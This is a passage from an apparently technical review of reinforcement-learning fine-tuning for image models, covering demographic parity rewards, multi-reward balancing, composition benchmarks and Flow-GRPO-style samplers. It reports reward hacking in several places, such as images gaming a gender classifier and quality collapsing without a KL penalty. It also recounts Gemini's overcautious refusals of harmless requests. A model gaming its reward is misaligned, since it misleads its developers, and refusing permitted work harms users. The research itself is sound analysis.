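where q_d is the probability that an image falls in category d. For k above 1, this is highest when all the categories are equally likely. The benefit of raising q_d is k(1 − q_d)ᵏ⁻¹. In sets of four, that is 0.06 for a category with a 75% share and 3.3 for one with a 6.25% share, so the pressure falls almost entirely on the rare category.

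Onoda and colleagues score the balance among five perceived races from 0, when all images show one group, to 1, when the groups have equal shares. Measured with FairFace, a classifier trained on labelled photographs of faces, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.494 before training and 0.771 afterwards. If one group dominated and the others shared the rest equally, these scores would correspond to a fall in the dominant group's share from about 60% to 38%. Measures of image quality and fit to the prompt stayed level or rose slightly.

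A version with count-based credit modelled on Fair-GRPO reached only 0.561. One likely reason is that counting gives no credit for a category with no images in the set, while MultiMaxPO can still give some credit to the image that comes closest to that category.

However, this score pools the images from all 200 test prompts, which can hide skew within individual prompts. A model that drew only men as doctors and only women as nurses would look balanced by gender. Most of the skew remained under a stricter test that looked at each prompt separately. All five groups appeared in 19% of the sets of 16 images, compared with 9% before training and 86% for a perfectly even generator.

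FLUX.1-dev improved less, from 0.387 to 0.581 as measured with FairFace. Training on neutral prompts about people did not improve its gender balance on occupations, because its images for the two kinds of prompt were skewed towards opposite genders, but training on occupations did. These results suggest that the model had partly learned to shift towards one gender, which supports the worry about what Stable Diffusion 2 learned from the skin-tone reward.

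### Corrections without reinforcement learning

A classifier is usually a neural network, so a trainer can also differentiate it. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, used this to train each image towards its own target label. Suppose a classifier labels 12 of 16 faces male and 4 female, and the target is half and half. Their distributional alignment loss reaches the target with the smallest overall change. It leaves the four female faces alone and pushes the four male faces that the classifier is least sure about towards the female label. The full method averages over random draws from the target distribution and skips faces whose assignment is too uncertain.

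The loss also includes penalties that keep each image similar to the one the original model would have made from the same noise. When backpropagating through the sampler, the group dropped the gradient terms that link one denoising step to another, because they made the gradient explode.

They measured bias as the difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over all pairs of groups. With four racial groups, the score is 0 for an even split, 0.35 for counts of 12, 2, 1 and 1, and at most 0.5. On 50 occupations not used in training, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score for race fell from 0.42 to 0.09 when they corrected race and gender together. Very little racial skew remained, since even a perfectly even generator would score about 0.06 by chance with the 80 images they used per prompt.

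This is a far more complete correction than the one Zhang and colleagues achieved, but the test was easier. Training and test prompts shared the template "a photo of the face of a …, a person", with only the occupation changed. On 40 more varied prompts from LAION captions, racial bias fell 23%, from 0.39 to 0.30, which is much closer to the 14% and 19% for reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different measures and categories, but both sets of results suggest that the correction weakens on prompts unlike those used in training.

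Correcting bias in one attribute can also worsen bias in another. When Shen and colleagues trained only for racial balance, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Training for racial and gender balance together reduced gender bias to 0.16.

In their experiments, tuning the denoising network damaged skin texture and sometimes produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would assign to the other, a form of reward hacking. They recommend tuning the text encoder instead. Training only five tokens placed in front of the prompt cut gender bias from 0.67 to 0.24.

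*LightFair* (2025) also adjusts only the text encoder. The encoding of "CEO" is closer to those of pictures of men, while the encoding of "nurse" is closer to those of pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, a larger gap between the two distances correlated with a stronger gender bias in the generated images. The method moves each occupation's encoding until it is equally far from both groups. It uses the adjusted encoder only in the later denoising steps, to protect the rest of the picture. Its training burden on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about a quarter of that of earlier methods. But the denoising network amplified the encoder's bias in the experiments, so a balanced encoding doesn't guarantee balanced pictures.

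*LightFair* also aims to make pictures of each group equally good, which a parity score doesn't measure. A model could draw four skin tones equally often and still make worse pictures of people with dark skin.

The most direct remedy is to continue ordinary training on more balanced images. Chen and colleagues tried this with a set of faces taken partly from FairFace. The fairness score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.521 to 0.619, a smaller gain than with Fair-GRPO. Its score for aesthetic quality fell from 5.79 to 5.34, compared with 5.76 under Fair-GRPO. The model seems to have learned the look of the new photographs as well as their balance.

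Rewriting the prompt requires no training. A program can add "female" or "dark-skinned" to a random share of requests, or add a sentence saying that anyone can do the job. In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, adding attribute words almost perfectly balanced gender and came close for pale skin, but hardly helped with glasses. Adding the sentence reduced the gender skew but worsened the skin-tone skew, raising its divergence from 0.308 to 0.644. Rewriting takes little compute and is easy to undo, but it leaves the model's own biases unchanged and needs a rule for which prompts to rewrite.

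### Which shares should the model aim for?

All these methods need a target, and technical results can't determine what it should be. Zhang and colleagues aim for equal shares of each skin tone. The case for this is that a prompt such as "a dentist" doesn't mention skin tone, so there is no reason to favour one. Equal shares also require no population statistics, which don't exist for most prompts, such as "a person holding an umbrella".

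But what counts as equal depends on how people are grouped. Shen and colleagues put white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one of four classes, so the three together get 25%. Onoda and colleagues use five classes, which gives white people 20% and Latino people another 20%, and leaves Middle Eastern people without a class. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias in video models, uses seven groups, so an equal split would give each about 14%.

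The alternative is to match the real world, as in audits that compare generated workers with labour statistics. This requires choosing a country and a year, even though image models have users everywhere. Matching the statistics also carries the results of past exclusion into new pictures. If few members of a group have been able to become judges, the model will keep showing few of them as judges.

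Users would also rarely see people from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of a population, a perfectly calibrated model leaves it out of 81% of sets of four images. It leaves the group out of 44% of sets of 16, which would also make the training reward very noisy.

Cai and colleagues measure distance from equal shares because it exposes a model's defaults under neutral prompts, but they say that real shares may legitimately differ between regions and uses. Equal shares can therefore be a useful baseline for measurement without being the right goal for training. This matters when a parity score is used as a reward, because the model is then trained towards equal shares.

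A third option is to let someone specify the distribution. Shen and colleagues argue that ideas of fairness vary with context and that absolute equality isn't always ideal. To demonstrate a different target, they trained for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. The average share of old people was 24.8%, although it varied between occupations.

The parity formula can do the same if the trainer replaces ¼ with any chosen share for each class. Someone still has to choose those shares, and few users would, so the company's default would be the target for almost everyone.

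Much of the disagreement arises because pictures serve different purposes. Someone illustrating a report on the current legal profession has reason to want skin tones in the same proportions as among real lawyers, while someone making a poster to recruit law students may want to show that anyone can apply. Both might type "a group of lawyers", and a model with one fixed distribution of skin tones can't suit both.

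### When the prompt already implies an answer

The dispute is mainly about open prompts. A fixed target causes a different problem when the prompt implies who should appear, and Google's Gemini is the best-known example. In February 2024, users shared images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, which Gemini had generated in response to requests for German soldiers of 1943. On February 22, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

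The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in a company blog post. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model.

Zhang and colleagues trained a different model, so their skin-tone reward did not cause that mistake, but their method could lead to a similar one. Their filter removed captions with explicit words for race or ethnicity, but a caption such as "a Viking on a ship" contains none. The reward would push for equal shares of four skin tones among Vikings, just as it does among dentists.

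The filter also kept prompts that name an ethnicity out of the skin-tone training, and the two test sets measured only how even the results were. The scores therefore don't show whether the model followed a request for, say, a Korean grandmother as well as it did before that training.

Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their equal target suits prompts that leave appearance open but not prompts whose context implies a particular group. Their method can give categories different weights, but they didn't tune them, and someone would still have to choose the weights for different prompts. This choice is easy for a prompt about German soldiers in 1943 but much harder for "a crowd in London".

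### What a classifier can see

Each target in this section sets the share of generated people who should receive each label, and a classifier assigns the labels from appearance alone. Generated people have no real identity, so the labels can at best match what viewers would perceive.

Classifiers agree with people less about ethnicity than about gender. When Cai and colleagues compared the combined votes of three vision-language models with human judgments on 400 videos, the correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. Their bias measurements hardly changed when they kept only the videos on which people and models agreed, so the errors didn't overturn their findings about large skews. Small errors matter more in training, because the model adjusts to the classifier's output.

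Suppose a skin-tone classifier labels one in five of the lightest faces as the next tone and makes no other mistakes. When a model earns a perfect reward, the classifier will assign 25% of its faces to each label. But the lightest tone will actually make up 31% of the faces and the next one 19%, because some of the lightest faces are counted as the next tone. Neither the reward nor a test with the same classifier would reveal this imbalance, so further training on that reward can't correct it.

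The choice of classifier also changes how biased a model appears. On the evenness score of Onoda and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before MultiMaxPO training scored 0.494 with FairFace, 0.423 with CLIP and 0.286 with a vision-language model. MultiMaxPO improved the score with all three classifiers, which is much better evidence than an improvement with only one.

Categories also leave people out. Shen and colleagues merged several racial groups because their classifiers could not reliably distinguish them, so a model could meet the target without drawing any Latino people. They also treated gender as binary, citing the lack of public data and the difficulty of representing non-binary people visually. Chen and colleagues call such categories inherently reductive and warn that others could misuse the classifiers, which they plan to release for research only.

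Skin tone avoids some of the problems with racial labels because it is visible in the picture, although lighting and colour balance affect how dark a face looks. It is also a narrower property. Because the parity reward does not measure facial features, hair or clothing, a model could earn the full reward by drawing the same few faces in four shades.

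## Can one model be tuned for taste, composition and diversity at once?

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of Stable Diffusion 2 on human preference and another on skin tone. Because a developer may want both improvements in the same model, the group then trained a single model on both rewards and a third for composition, which measures whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for.

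### The composition reward

The group listed 532 common objects and set aside 82 for testing. Each training prompt joined two of the other 450 with "and", "next to", "near", "on side of" or "beside", as in "an apple next to an avocado". Taking each pair in both orders gives 450 × 449 × 5 prompts, or just over a million.

The reward comes from UniDet, an object detector. For each object o in the prompt, UniDet gives a confidence d(o, x₀) between 0 and 1 that the object appears in the image x₀. The reward is the average confidence over the n objects in the prompt:

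r(x₀, c) = (1/n) · Σ d(o, x₀)

The tests used 300 prompts with objects from training and 300 with the objects the group had set aside:

| Model | Seen objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.221 | 0.231 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (base) | 0.094 | 0.102 |
| RAFT | 0.092 | 0.094 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.056 | 0.072 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the base model's score. The gain was almost the same for unseen objects (0.129) as for seen ones (0.127), so the improvement wasn't limited to the 450 training objects. The unseen objects were new only to this stage of training, since the base model's web data probably included all of them.

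The reward formula includes the objects named in the prompt but not the phrase "next to". An image with an apple and an avocado in opposite corners can score as high as one where they touch. Although Zhang and colleagues describe the prompts as specifying a spatial relationship, the experiment shows only that the model learned to include both objects more often or to draw them more recognizably.

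The average also lets high confidence in one object make up for low confidence in another. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same reward as two confidences of 0.5, although the first image probably lacks one of the objects.

### Training on three rewards

Joint training uses separate prompts for each reward: user prompts for preference, captions of people for skin tone, and object pairs for composition. In every iteration, the program takes the three tasks in turn, generating images from each task's prompts, scoring them with that task's reward alone, and updating the model as in the preference experiment. After the third task, it updates the model once on real images.

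This arrangement never adds an ImageReward score to a detector's confidence, so nobody has to decide how much each should count. Normalizing the rewards in each batch should also stop the reward with the widest range from dominating. The drawback is that each image gets only one kind of score. The skin-tone task doesn't penalize an ugly portrait, for example, and the objectives affect each other only because they change the same model weights.

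The group compared the joint model with the base model and with three models that each trained on a single reward. The scores are averages over the test sets for each measure, and lower parity scores mean more even skin tones:

| Training reward | ImageReward | Object detection | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
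| Composition only | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin tone only | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

### The alignment tax

Training on ImageReward alone made skin tones less even, raising the parity score from 0.567 to 0.659. If one tone dominates and the other three share the rest equally, these scores correspond to a dominant share of 74% before training and 82% after. The increase of 0.092 is slightly larger than the 0.088 reduction from training on skin tone alone. A developer who tuned this model for taste and checked only taste would have missed the added skew.

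Training on skin tone alone also hurt the other two objectives, cutting the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093 and the detection score from 0.098 to 0.076. Composition training did little harm by comparison. It slightly raised the ImageReward score and worsened the parity score by only 0.008.

Zhang and colleagues call these losses an "alignment tax", a term from work on language models. They suggest that a model trained on one aspect of its images may learn to neglect the others. ImageReward may also favour some groups of people over others, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found demographic biases in preference models.

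### How much did the joint model keep?

The joint model beat the base model on all three measures, and Zhang and colleagues say it achieved over 80% of the single-reward models' performance on each. Its portraits of people at work also looked better than those from the model trained only on skin tone.

That figure is consistent with the ratios between the final scores, which are 90% for ImageReward, 81% for detection and 96% for parity (0.479 / 0.499, because lower is better). But these ratios include what the base model could already do. By the same calculation, the base model reaches 84% on parity without any reward training (0.479 / 0.567).

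A better test is how much of each improvement over the base model survived:

| Measure | Gain with one reward | Gain with all three | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.783 − 0.273 = 0.510 | 0.701 − 0.273 = 0.428 | 84% |
| Object detection | 0.226 − 0.098 = 0.128 | 0.182 − 0.098 = 0.084 | 66% |
| Parity score | 0.567 − 0.479 = 0.088 | 0.567 − 0.499 = 0.068 | 77% |

On this basis only preference passes 80%, and composition loses a third of its gain. Joint training still worked, because it improved skin-tone balance, which preference training alone had made worse. But it protected only the qualities that had a reward, so gender or age balance could have worsened without affecting any of these scores.

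### Adding rewards together

Later methods usually give each image several scores. *JoyAI-Image* describes a recent image model that its developers trained with Flow-GRPO on an aesthetic reward and a text-alignment reward, and the 2026 paper reports better results on both. The simplest way to combine scores is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

The weights are hard to choose because rewards have different ranges. If one reward typically varies by 1 between images generated from the same prompt and another by 0.1, equal weights give the first about ten times as much influence. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a method called Multi-GRPO that avoids this problem by calculating a normalized advantage for each reward, then taking the weighted sum.

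Rewards can also pull the model in different directions. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. Three were general: the preference models PickScore and HPSv2, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its text. The other two were the accuracy of lettering and GenEval, an automated test of objects, colours, counts and positions. The table compares their method with other ways of training the same model:

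| Training | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| GenEval only | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.293 | 0.274 |
| Lettering only | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| PickScore only | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.280 | 0.316 |
| Rewards in sequence | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
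| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54, so a newer model also showed an alignment tax. Training on the weighted sum gave lower PickScore and CLIPScore results than no training at all, even though the sum included both.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by pointing out that most images are informative about only some of the rewards. For example, a picture of a cat can't be used to judge lettering, and a picture with perfect lettering may be plain. Adding the scores together obscures the useful one. In 80% of the individual batches they checked, the update from the weighted sum worked against at least one reward.

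MARBLE instead calculates a separate gradient for each reward, scales the gradients to the same length and looks for a direction that improves every reward. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the first reward rises fastest in the direction (3, 0) and the second in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Adding these two gradients without scaling them gives (2.4, 0.8). The dot product of this sum with the second gradient is 2.4 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.8, so a small step in the direction of the sum lowers the second reward.

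Scaling the first direction to length 1 gives (1, 0), and the second already has length 1. The method then takes the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the two, which here is the midpoint, (0.2, 0.4). Its dot product with each direction is 0.2, so a small step along it raises both rewards.

Calculating five gradients at every step slowed training to 0.56 times its speed with a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues therefore recalculated the balance between rewards only every ten steps and smoothed it over time, which raised the speed to 0.97 times.

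The MARBLE paper reports improvements in all five rewards, but the evidence for CLIPScore is weak. It rose only from 0.285 to 0.286, and in a separate comparison of the method's components, the full version scored 0.283. Training on the rewards in sequence gave higher PickScore and CLIPScore than MARBLE, but it required planning the order and length of the stages and returning to earlier rewards so that the model didn't lose what it had learned.

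The training algorithm affects the size of the tax too. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned FLUX.1 Dev in two ways with the same rewards. Its GenEval score fell to 0.54 with DanceGRPO but reached 0.67 with their own method. They replaced the usual advantage with

A = sign(Δ) · |Δ|^(1+γ)

where Δ is the difference between an image's reward and the average for its prompt, and γ is above 0. With γ = 1, a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. Tiny differences, which may be noise in the reward model, therefore have little effect. Sun and colleagues also cite the finding by Hong and colleagues that combining several rewards reduces reward hacking only to a limited extent.

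### Ranking images without weights

Another group of methods avoids weights when choosing which images to learn from. One image dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose three images have these scores for beauty and fit to the prompt:

- A: 0.9 and 0.3
- B: 0.5 and 0.8
- C: 0.4 and 0.2

A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. B wins 1.3 to 1.2 with equal weights, but A wins 2.1 to 1.8 if beauty counts double. C comes last with any positive weights. A and B form the Pareto set, the set of images that no other image dominates.

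*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) summarizes several methods for handling conflicting rewards. Parrot (2024) uses an additional network to expand each prompt and selects images that dominate on all rewards for reinforcement learning. BalancedPO takes a majority vote among the rewards. *POCA* (2026), which deals with images containing text, sorts images into Pareto sets and drops the ambiguous ones.

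Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, first put the rewards on a common scale. Their method, CaPO, generates N images per prompt with the original model and converts each score into an average probability of winning against the others:

calibrated reward of image i = average of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other images j

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the calibrated rewards are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. If the top score were 10, its reward would rise only to about 1.00, so one extreme score can't outweigh the other rewards.

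CaPO then pairs an image from the Pareto set with one that dominates no other image. It trains the model to match the difference between their calibrated rewards, much as PRDP does with ordinary rewards. CaPO still uses weights here, because it computes that difference from an equally weighted average of the calibrated rewards.

Lee and colleagues also tuned SDXL on a single reward, an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse images, the tuned model beat the original in 81.8% of comparisons on that reward, but in only 46.4% on fit to the prompt. With CaPO, the figures were 83.1% and 49.6%, so it improved the aesthetic score about as much with almost no loss of fit. These comparisons used reward models, not human raters. The group reports that CaPO also outperformed DPO in training with several rewards.

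The five rewards in *MARBLE* and the aesthetic, preference and text-matching rewards in CaPO's single-reward tests all score one image at a time, so none of them measures skin-tone parity or any similar property of a group of images. These results therefore address the conflict between taste and composition, but not the sharper conflict that Zhang and colleagues found between taste and diversity.

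### Current models on composition tests

GenEval has 553 short prompts and tests some of what the composition reward left out, including whether one object is above, below, left or right of another. It uses an object detector to find the objects and simple geometry to work out their positions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared GenEval's results with more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models.

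By human judgement, Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 42.5% of the prompts right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7% when a program first expanded the prompts. The automated score for those Gemini images was only 82.1%. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs and did worse on the output of newer models, so the gap between its scores and human ones grew over the years. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 rated 190 of 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong as correct, though this check couldn't reveal any wrong images that GenEval had passed.

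GenEval is therefore nearly useless for ranking the best models and doubtful as a reward. A model that trains on it and scores 0.95 has learned to satisfy an outdated detector, and people might score the same images differently. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites the benchmark's heavy reuse, and the tuning of models to it, as further reasons to add a newer test.

*FiRe* (2026) describes two harder tests, GenEval++, which has 280 more complex prompts, and DPG-Bench, which has 1,065 long ones. GenEval 2 is also harder. Each of its 800 prompts has 3 to 10 elements to get right, such as an object, a count, a colour or a relation. One example is "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows".

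In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, the best model, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of this gap arises because one wrong element fails the whole prompt. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, the model would complete about 38% of prompts of these lengths. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the presence of objects, which is nearly solved for this model, but didn't test their positions, which remain difficult.

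Preference models are of little help here. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared PickScore with GenEval 2 on about 308,000 images from four recent models. For pairs of images made from the same prompt, the two measures ranked the same image higher only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Their own method, CAST, gives every element of the prompt its own advantage. A vision-language model also estimates which part of the image each element depends on, and the update changes that part most. They tested it on two of the strongest open models. The table gives GenEval 2 scores as percentages. The overall scores appear to count elements rather than whole prompts, so they aren't comparable with the 35.8% above.

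| Model | Training reward | Overall | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | None | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 |
| | Preference | 81.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 |
| | All elements in one score | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 |
| | Separate elements (CAST) | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | None | 78.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| | Preference | 77.9 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| | All elements in one score | 79.6 | 70.5 | 58.6 |
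| | Separate elements (CAST) | 80.8 | 72.4 | 60.5 |

The same vision-language model scored the images in training and in this test, so some of the improvement may come from learning quirks in its scoring. Both models also scored slightly higher on a separate benchmark of overall quality, which suggests the pictures at least didn't get worse.

Preference training slightly lowered the composition score of FLUX.2-dev, a current model, an effect known as an alignment tax. On Qwen-Image-2512, combining all the elements into one score raised the counting score by 3.4 points but lowered the position score by 1.0. Even with a separate reward for each element, the model's position score rose by less than one point.

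## How is it done on the larger models of 2025 and 2026?

By 2025 the leading open image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, were flow-matching models. Their usual samplers add no fresh noise, so a policy gradient has no step probabilities to raise or lower. Some researchers put randomness back into the sampler and then trained it much as DDPO does. Others avoided step probabilities by training on finished images with a reward-weighted version of the usual flow-matching loss.

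### Making the sampler random

In May 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, published nearly the same way of adding randomness. The ordinary sampler moves from time t to the slightly earlier time t − Δt by following the predicted velocity v_θ:

xₜ₋Δₜ = xₜ − v_θ · Δt

Adding fresh noise to this step would leave the image noisier than the network expects at that time. The new samplers therefore also remove a little more of the noise that is already there. The velocity provides an estimate of that noise. A training blend is xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε and its velocity is ε − x₀, so

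xₜ + (1 − t) · (ε − x₀) = ε

With the network's prediction in place of the true velocity, the same sum gives the estimated noise ε̂. The random step is then

xₜ₋Δₜ = xₜ − v_θ · Δt − (σₜ² / 2t) · ε̂ · Δt + σₜ · √Δt · z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and σₜ sets its strength. With σₜ = 0, this is the ordinary step again.

The pixel from the earlier example has a value of 0.8 and a noise draw of −0.4, so its blend at t = 0.25 is 0.5 and its velocity is −1.2. The estimated noise is 0.5 + 0.75 × (−1.2) = −0.4, which matches the draw. Flow-GRPO sets σₜ = a · √(t / (1 − t)) with a = 0.7, which is about 0.40 here. For a step of 0.1, the ordinary sampler always moves the pixel to 0.62, while the random sampler draws the new value from a bell curve with a mean of 0.633 and a standard deviation of 0.128. The trainer can calculate the probability of each random step, so it can use the policy gradient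 again.

The size of the correction comes from an equation for how a cloud of random points spreads. Let p be the density of the noisy images at time t. Fresh noise changes p at the rate ½σₜ²∇²p, which flattens its peaks. Moving every point toward higher density with velocity ½σₜ²∇log p changes p at the rate −½σₜ²∇²p, which cancels the effect of the noise. For these blends of image and noise, ∇log p equals −ε̂ / t, which gives the extra term in the formula.

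The cancellation is exact only for a perfect network and infinitely small steps. In the samples Liu and colleagues show, the random and ordinary samplers give indistinguishable pictures with 40 steps, but with 10 steps the random sampler's colours drift and fine details blur.

### What Flow-GRPO achieved

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that researchers first used to train language models. Flow-GRPO generates 24 images for each prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own mean and standard deviation. It then maximizes the same clipped objective as DDPO, minus a KL penalty like DPOK's. With the random sampler, that penalty becomes a weighted squared difference between two velocities:

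KL = (Δt / 2) · [σₜ(1 − t) / (2t) + 1 / σₜ]² · ‖v_θ − v_base‖²

To save time, the group generated its training images in 10 steps instead of 40. These images are visibly worse, but each image's advantage depends only on how it compares with others from the same prompt. The change made training more than four times as fast and didn't lower the final reward. Cutting to five steps brought no consistent further gain. Rewards rose slowly with the noise level a set to 0.1 and faster at 0.7, but far higher settings ruined the images and training failed.

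The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for composition, lettering and human preference:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, colours on the right objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of lettering | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, by a different Liu and colleagues, describes the rise from 63% to 95% as a text-rendering result. In the original paper, that rise is in the overall GenEval score, and text rendering rose from 59% to 92%.

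The composition and lettering rewards followed simple rules. For counting, the reward was

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. Partial credit of this kind lets the model learn from near misses before it has ever drawn the right number.

The detector that scores GenEval also supplied the reward, but other results suggest that the model learned more than how to score well with that detector. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model scored 0.90 on 20 others, up from 0.64. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised its accuracy on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional spatial arrangements rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

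When trained on composition, the model reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the KL penalty, but without it, image quality on other prompts dropped sharply. DeQA, a score for visible distortions, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward fell from 0.87 to 0.44. With the penalty, DeQA was 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does more than stop training early, because the penalized model eventually reached the same reward with its image quality intact. They concede that this took longer and that some prompts still showed reward hacking.

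For the PickScore reward, leaving out the penalty didn't lower the quality scores, but different starting noises then produced nearly identical pictures. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty and left it out of DanceGRPO by default. The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement. An object counter doesn't measure how good a picture looks, so something else has to preserve its appearance, whereas a preference model already gives lower scores for some visible damage.

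### DanceGRPO

DanceGRPO uses the same kind of random sampler but starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, because separate starting noises led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. It also uses only a random 60% of the denoising steps in each update. When there are several rewards, it normalizes each one across the images for a prompt and adds up the resulting advantages.

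On FLUX.1-dev, a second reward prevented the kind of alignment tax that Zhang and colleagues had found in Stable Diffusion 2:

| Training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS alone gave pictures an unnatural, oily look and made them follow prompts less well. Adding the CLIP score reduced the HPS gain by about 40% but raised the GenEval score above the original model's, even though GenEval wasn't a reward.

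Xue and colleagues also compared training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. From a starting HPS score of 0.239, DanceGRPO reached 0.365, ReFL (a reward-gradient method) 0.357 and DDPO 0.297. Unlike ReFL, DanceGRPO doesn't need a differentiable reward, which saves a great deal of memory on video. DanceGRPO also raised the motion score of HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, from 1.37 to 3.85, though the scores came from the same reward model that guided the training.

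The group presents earlier policy-gradient methods as unstable beyond about 100 prompts. But Zhang and colleagues had already reported a stable run on a set of 1.5 million. Later work has mostly scaled up the image model instead of the prompt set:

| Study | Image model | Prompts | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | Set of 1.5 million | 128 A100 |
| Liu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 20,000 for lettering | 24 A800 |
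| Xue and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Over 10,000 | 32 H800 |

### Training on fewer steps

Most of the computation in these methods comes from running a large network at every denoising step, first to generate the images and again to update the weights. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation for updates by adding noise in only 4 of 25 sampling steps and keeping the rest deterministic. Training skips the deterministic steps because they have no probabilities to adjust.

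The four random steps form a window that starts at the noisy end, where the sampler determines the picture's layout. Every 25 iterations, the window moves one step towards the finished image. The runs on FLUX.1-dev lasted at most 300 iterations, so the window moved only a little past the middle, and the last ten steps were never trained directly. But all steps share the same weights, so training still changed what the model does in those last ten.

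The table compares versions trained on four preference models with equal weight:

| Training | Steps trained | Seconds per iteration | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.313 | 1.088 |
| DanceGRPO | 14 | 291 | 0.356 | 1.436 |
| DanceGRPO | 4, at random | 150 | 0.334 | 1.335 |
| MixGRPO | 4, in a window | 149 | 0.369 | 1.645 |
| MixGRPO-Flash, fixed window | 4, at the start | 83 | 0.357 | 1.624 |

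DanceGRPO with four steps was as fast as MixGRPO, so the time saved comes from training fewer steps. MixGRPO's better scores come from the window. One plausible reason is that when only four steps are random, differences between the final images depend only on those steps, so the reward is more informative about them. MixGRPO-Flash saves further time by taking larger deterministic steps after the window. Taking larger steps before the window made the images worse, increasingly so as training went on.

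All the scores in the table also served as training rewards. In a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained on HPS alone. The score on ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, rose from 1.088 to 1.396, while DanceGRPO reached 1.141. But the CLIP score fell from 0.388 to 0.372, so the improvement wasn't general. The researchers acknowledge that reward hacking still appears late in training and attribute it to the reward models.

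Reusing old images also reduces the number of new ones that must be generated. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from earlier models, with importance sampling to correct for the difference between those models and the current one. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* points out that when every update uses fresh samples instead, clipping has no effect, because the old and new models are the same.

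### Giving each step its own reward

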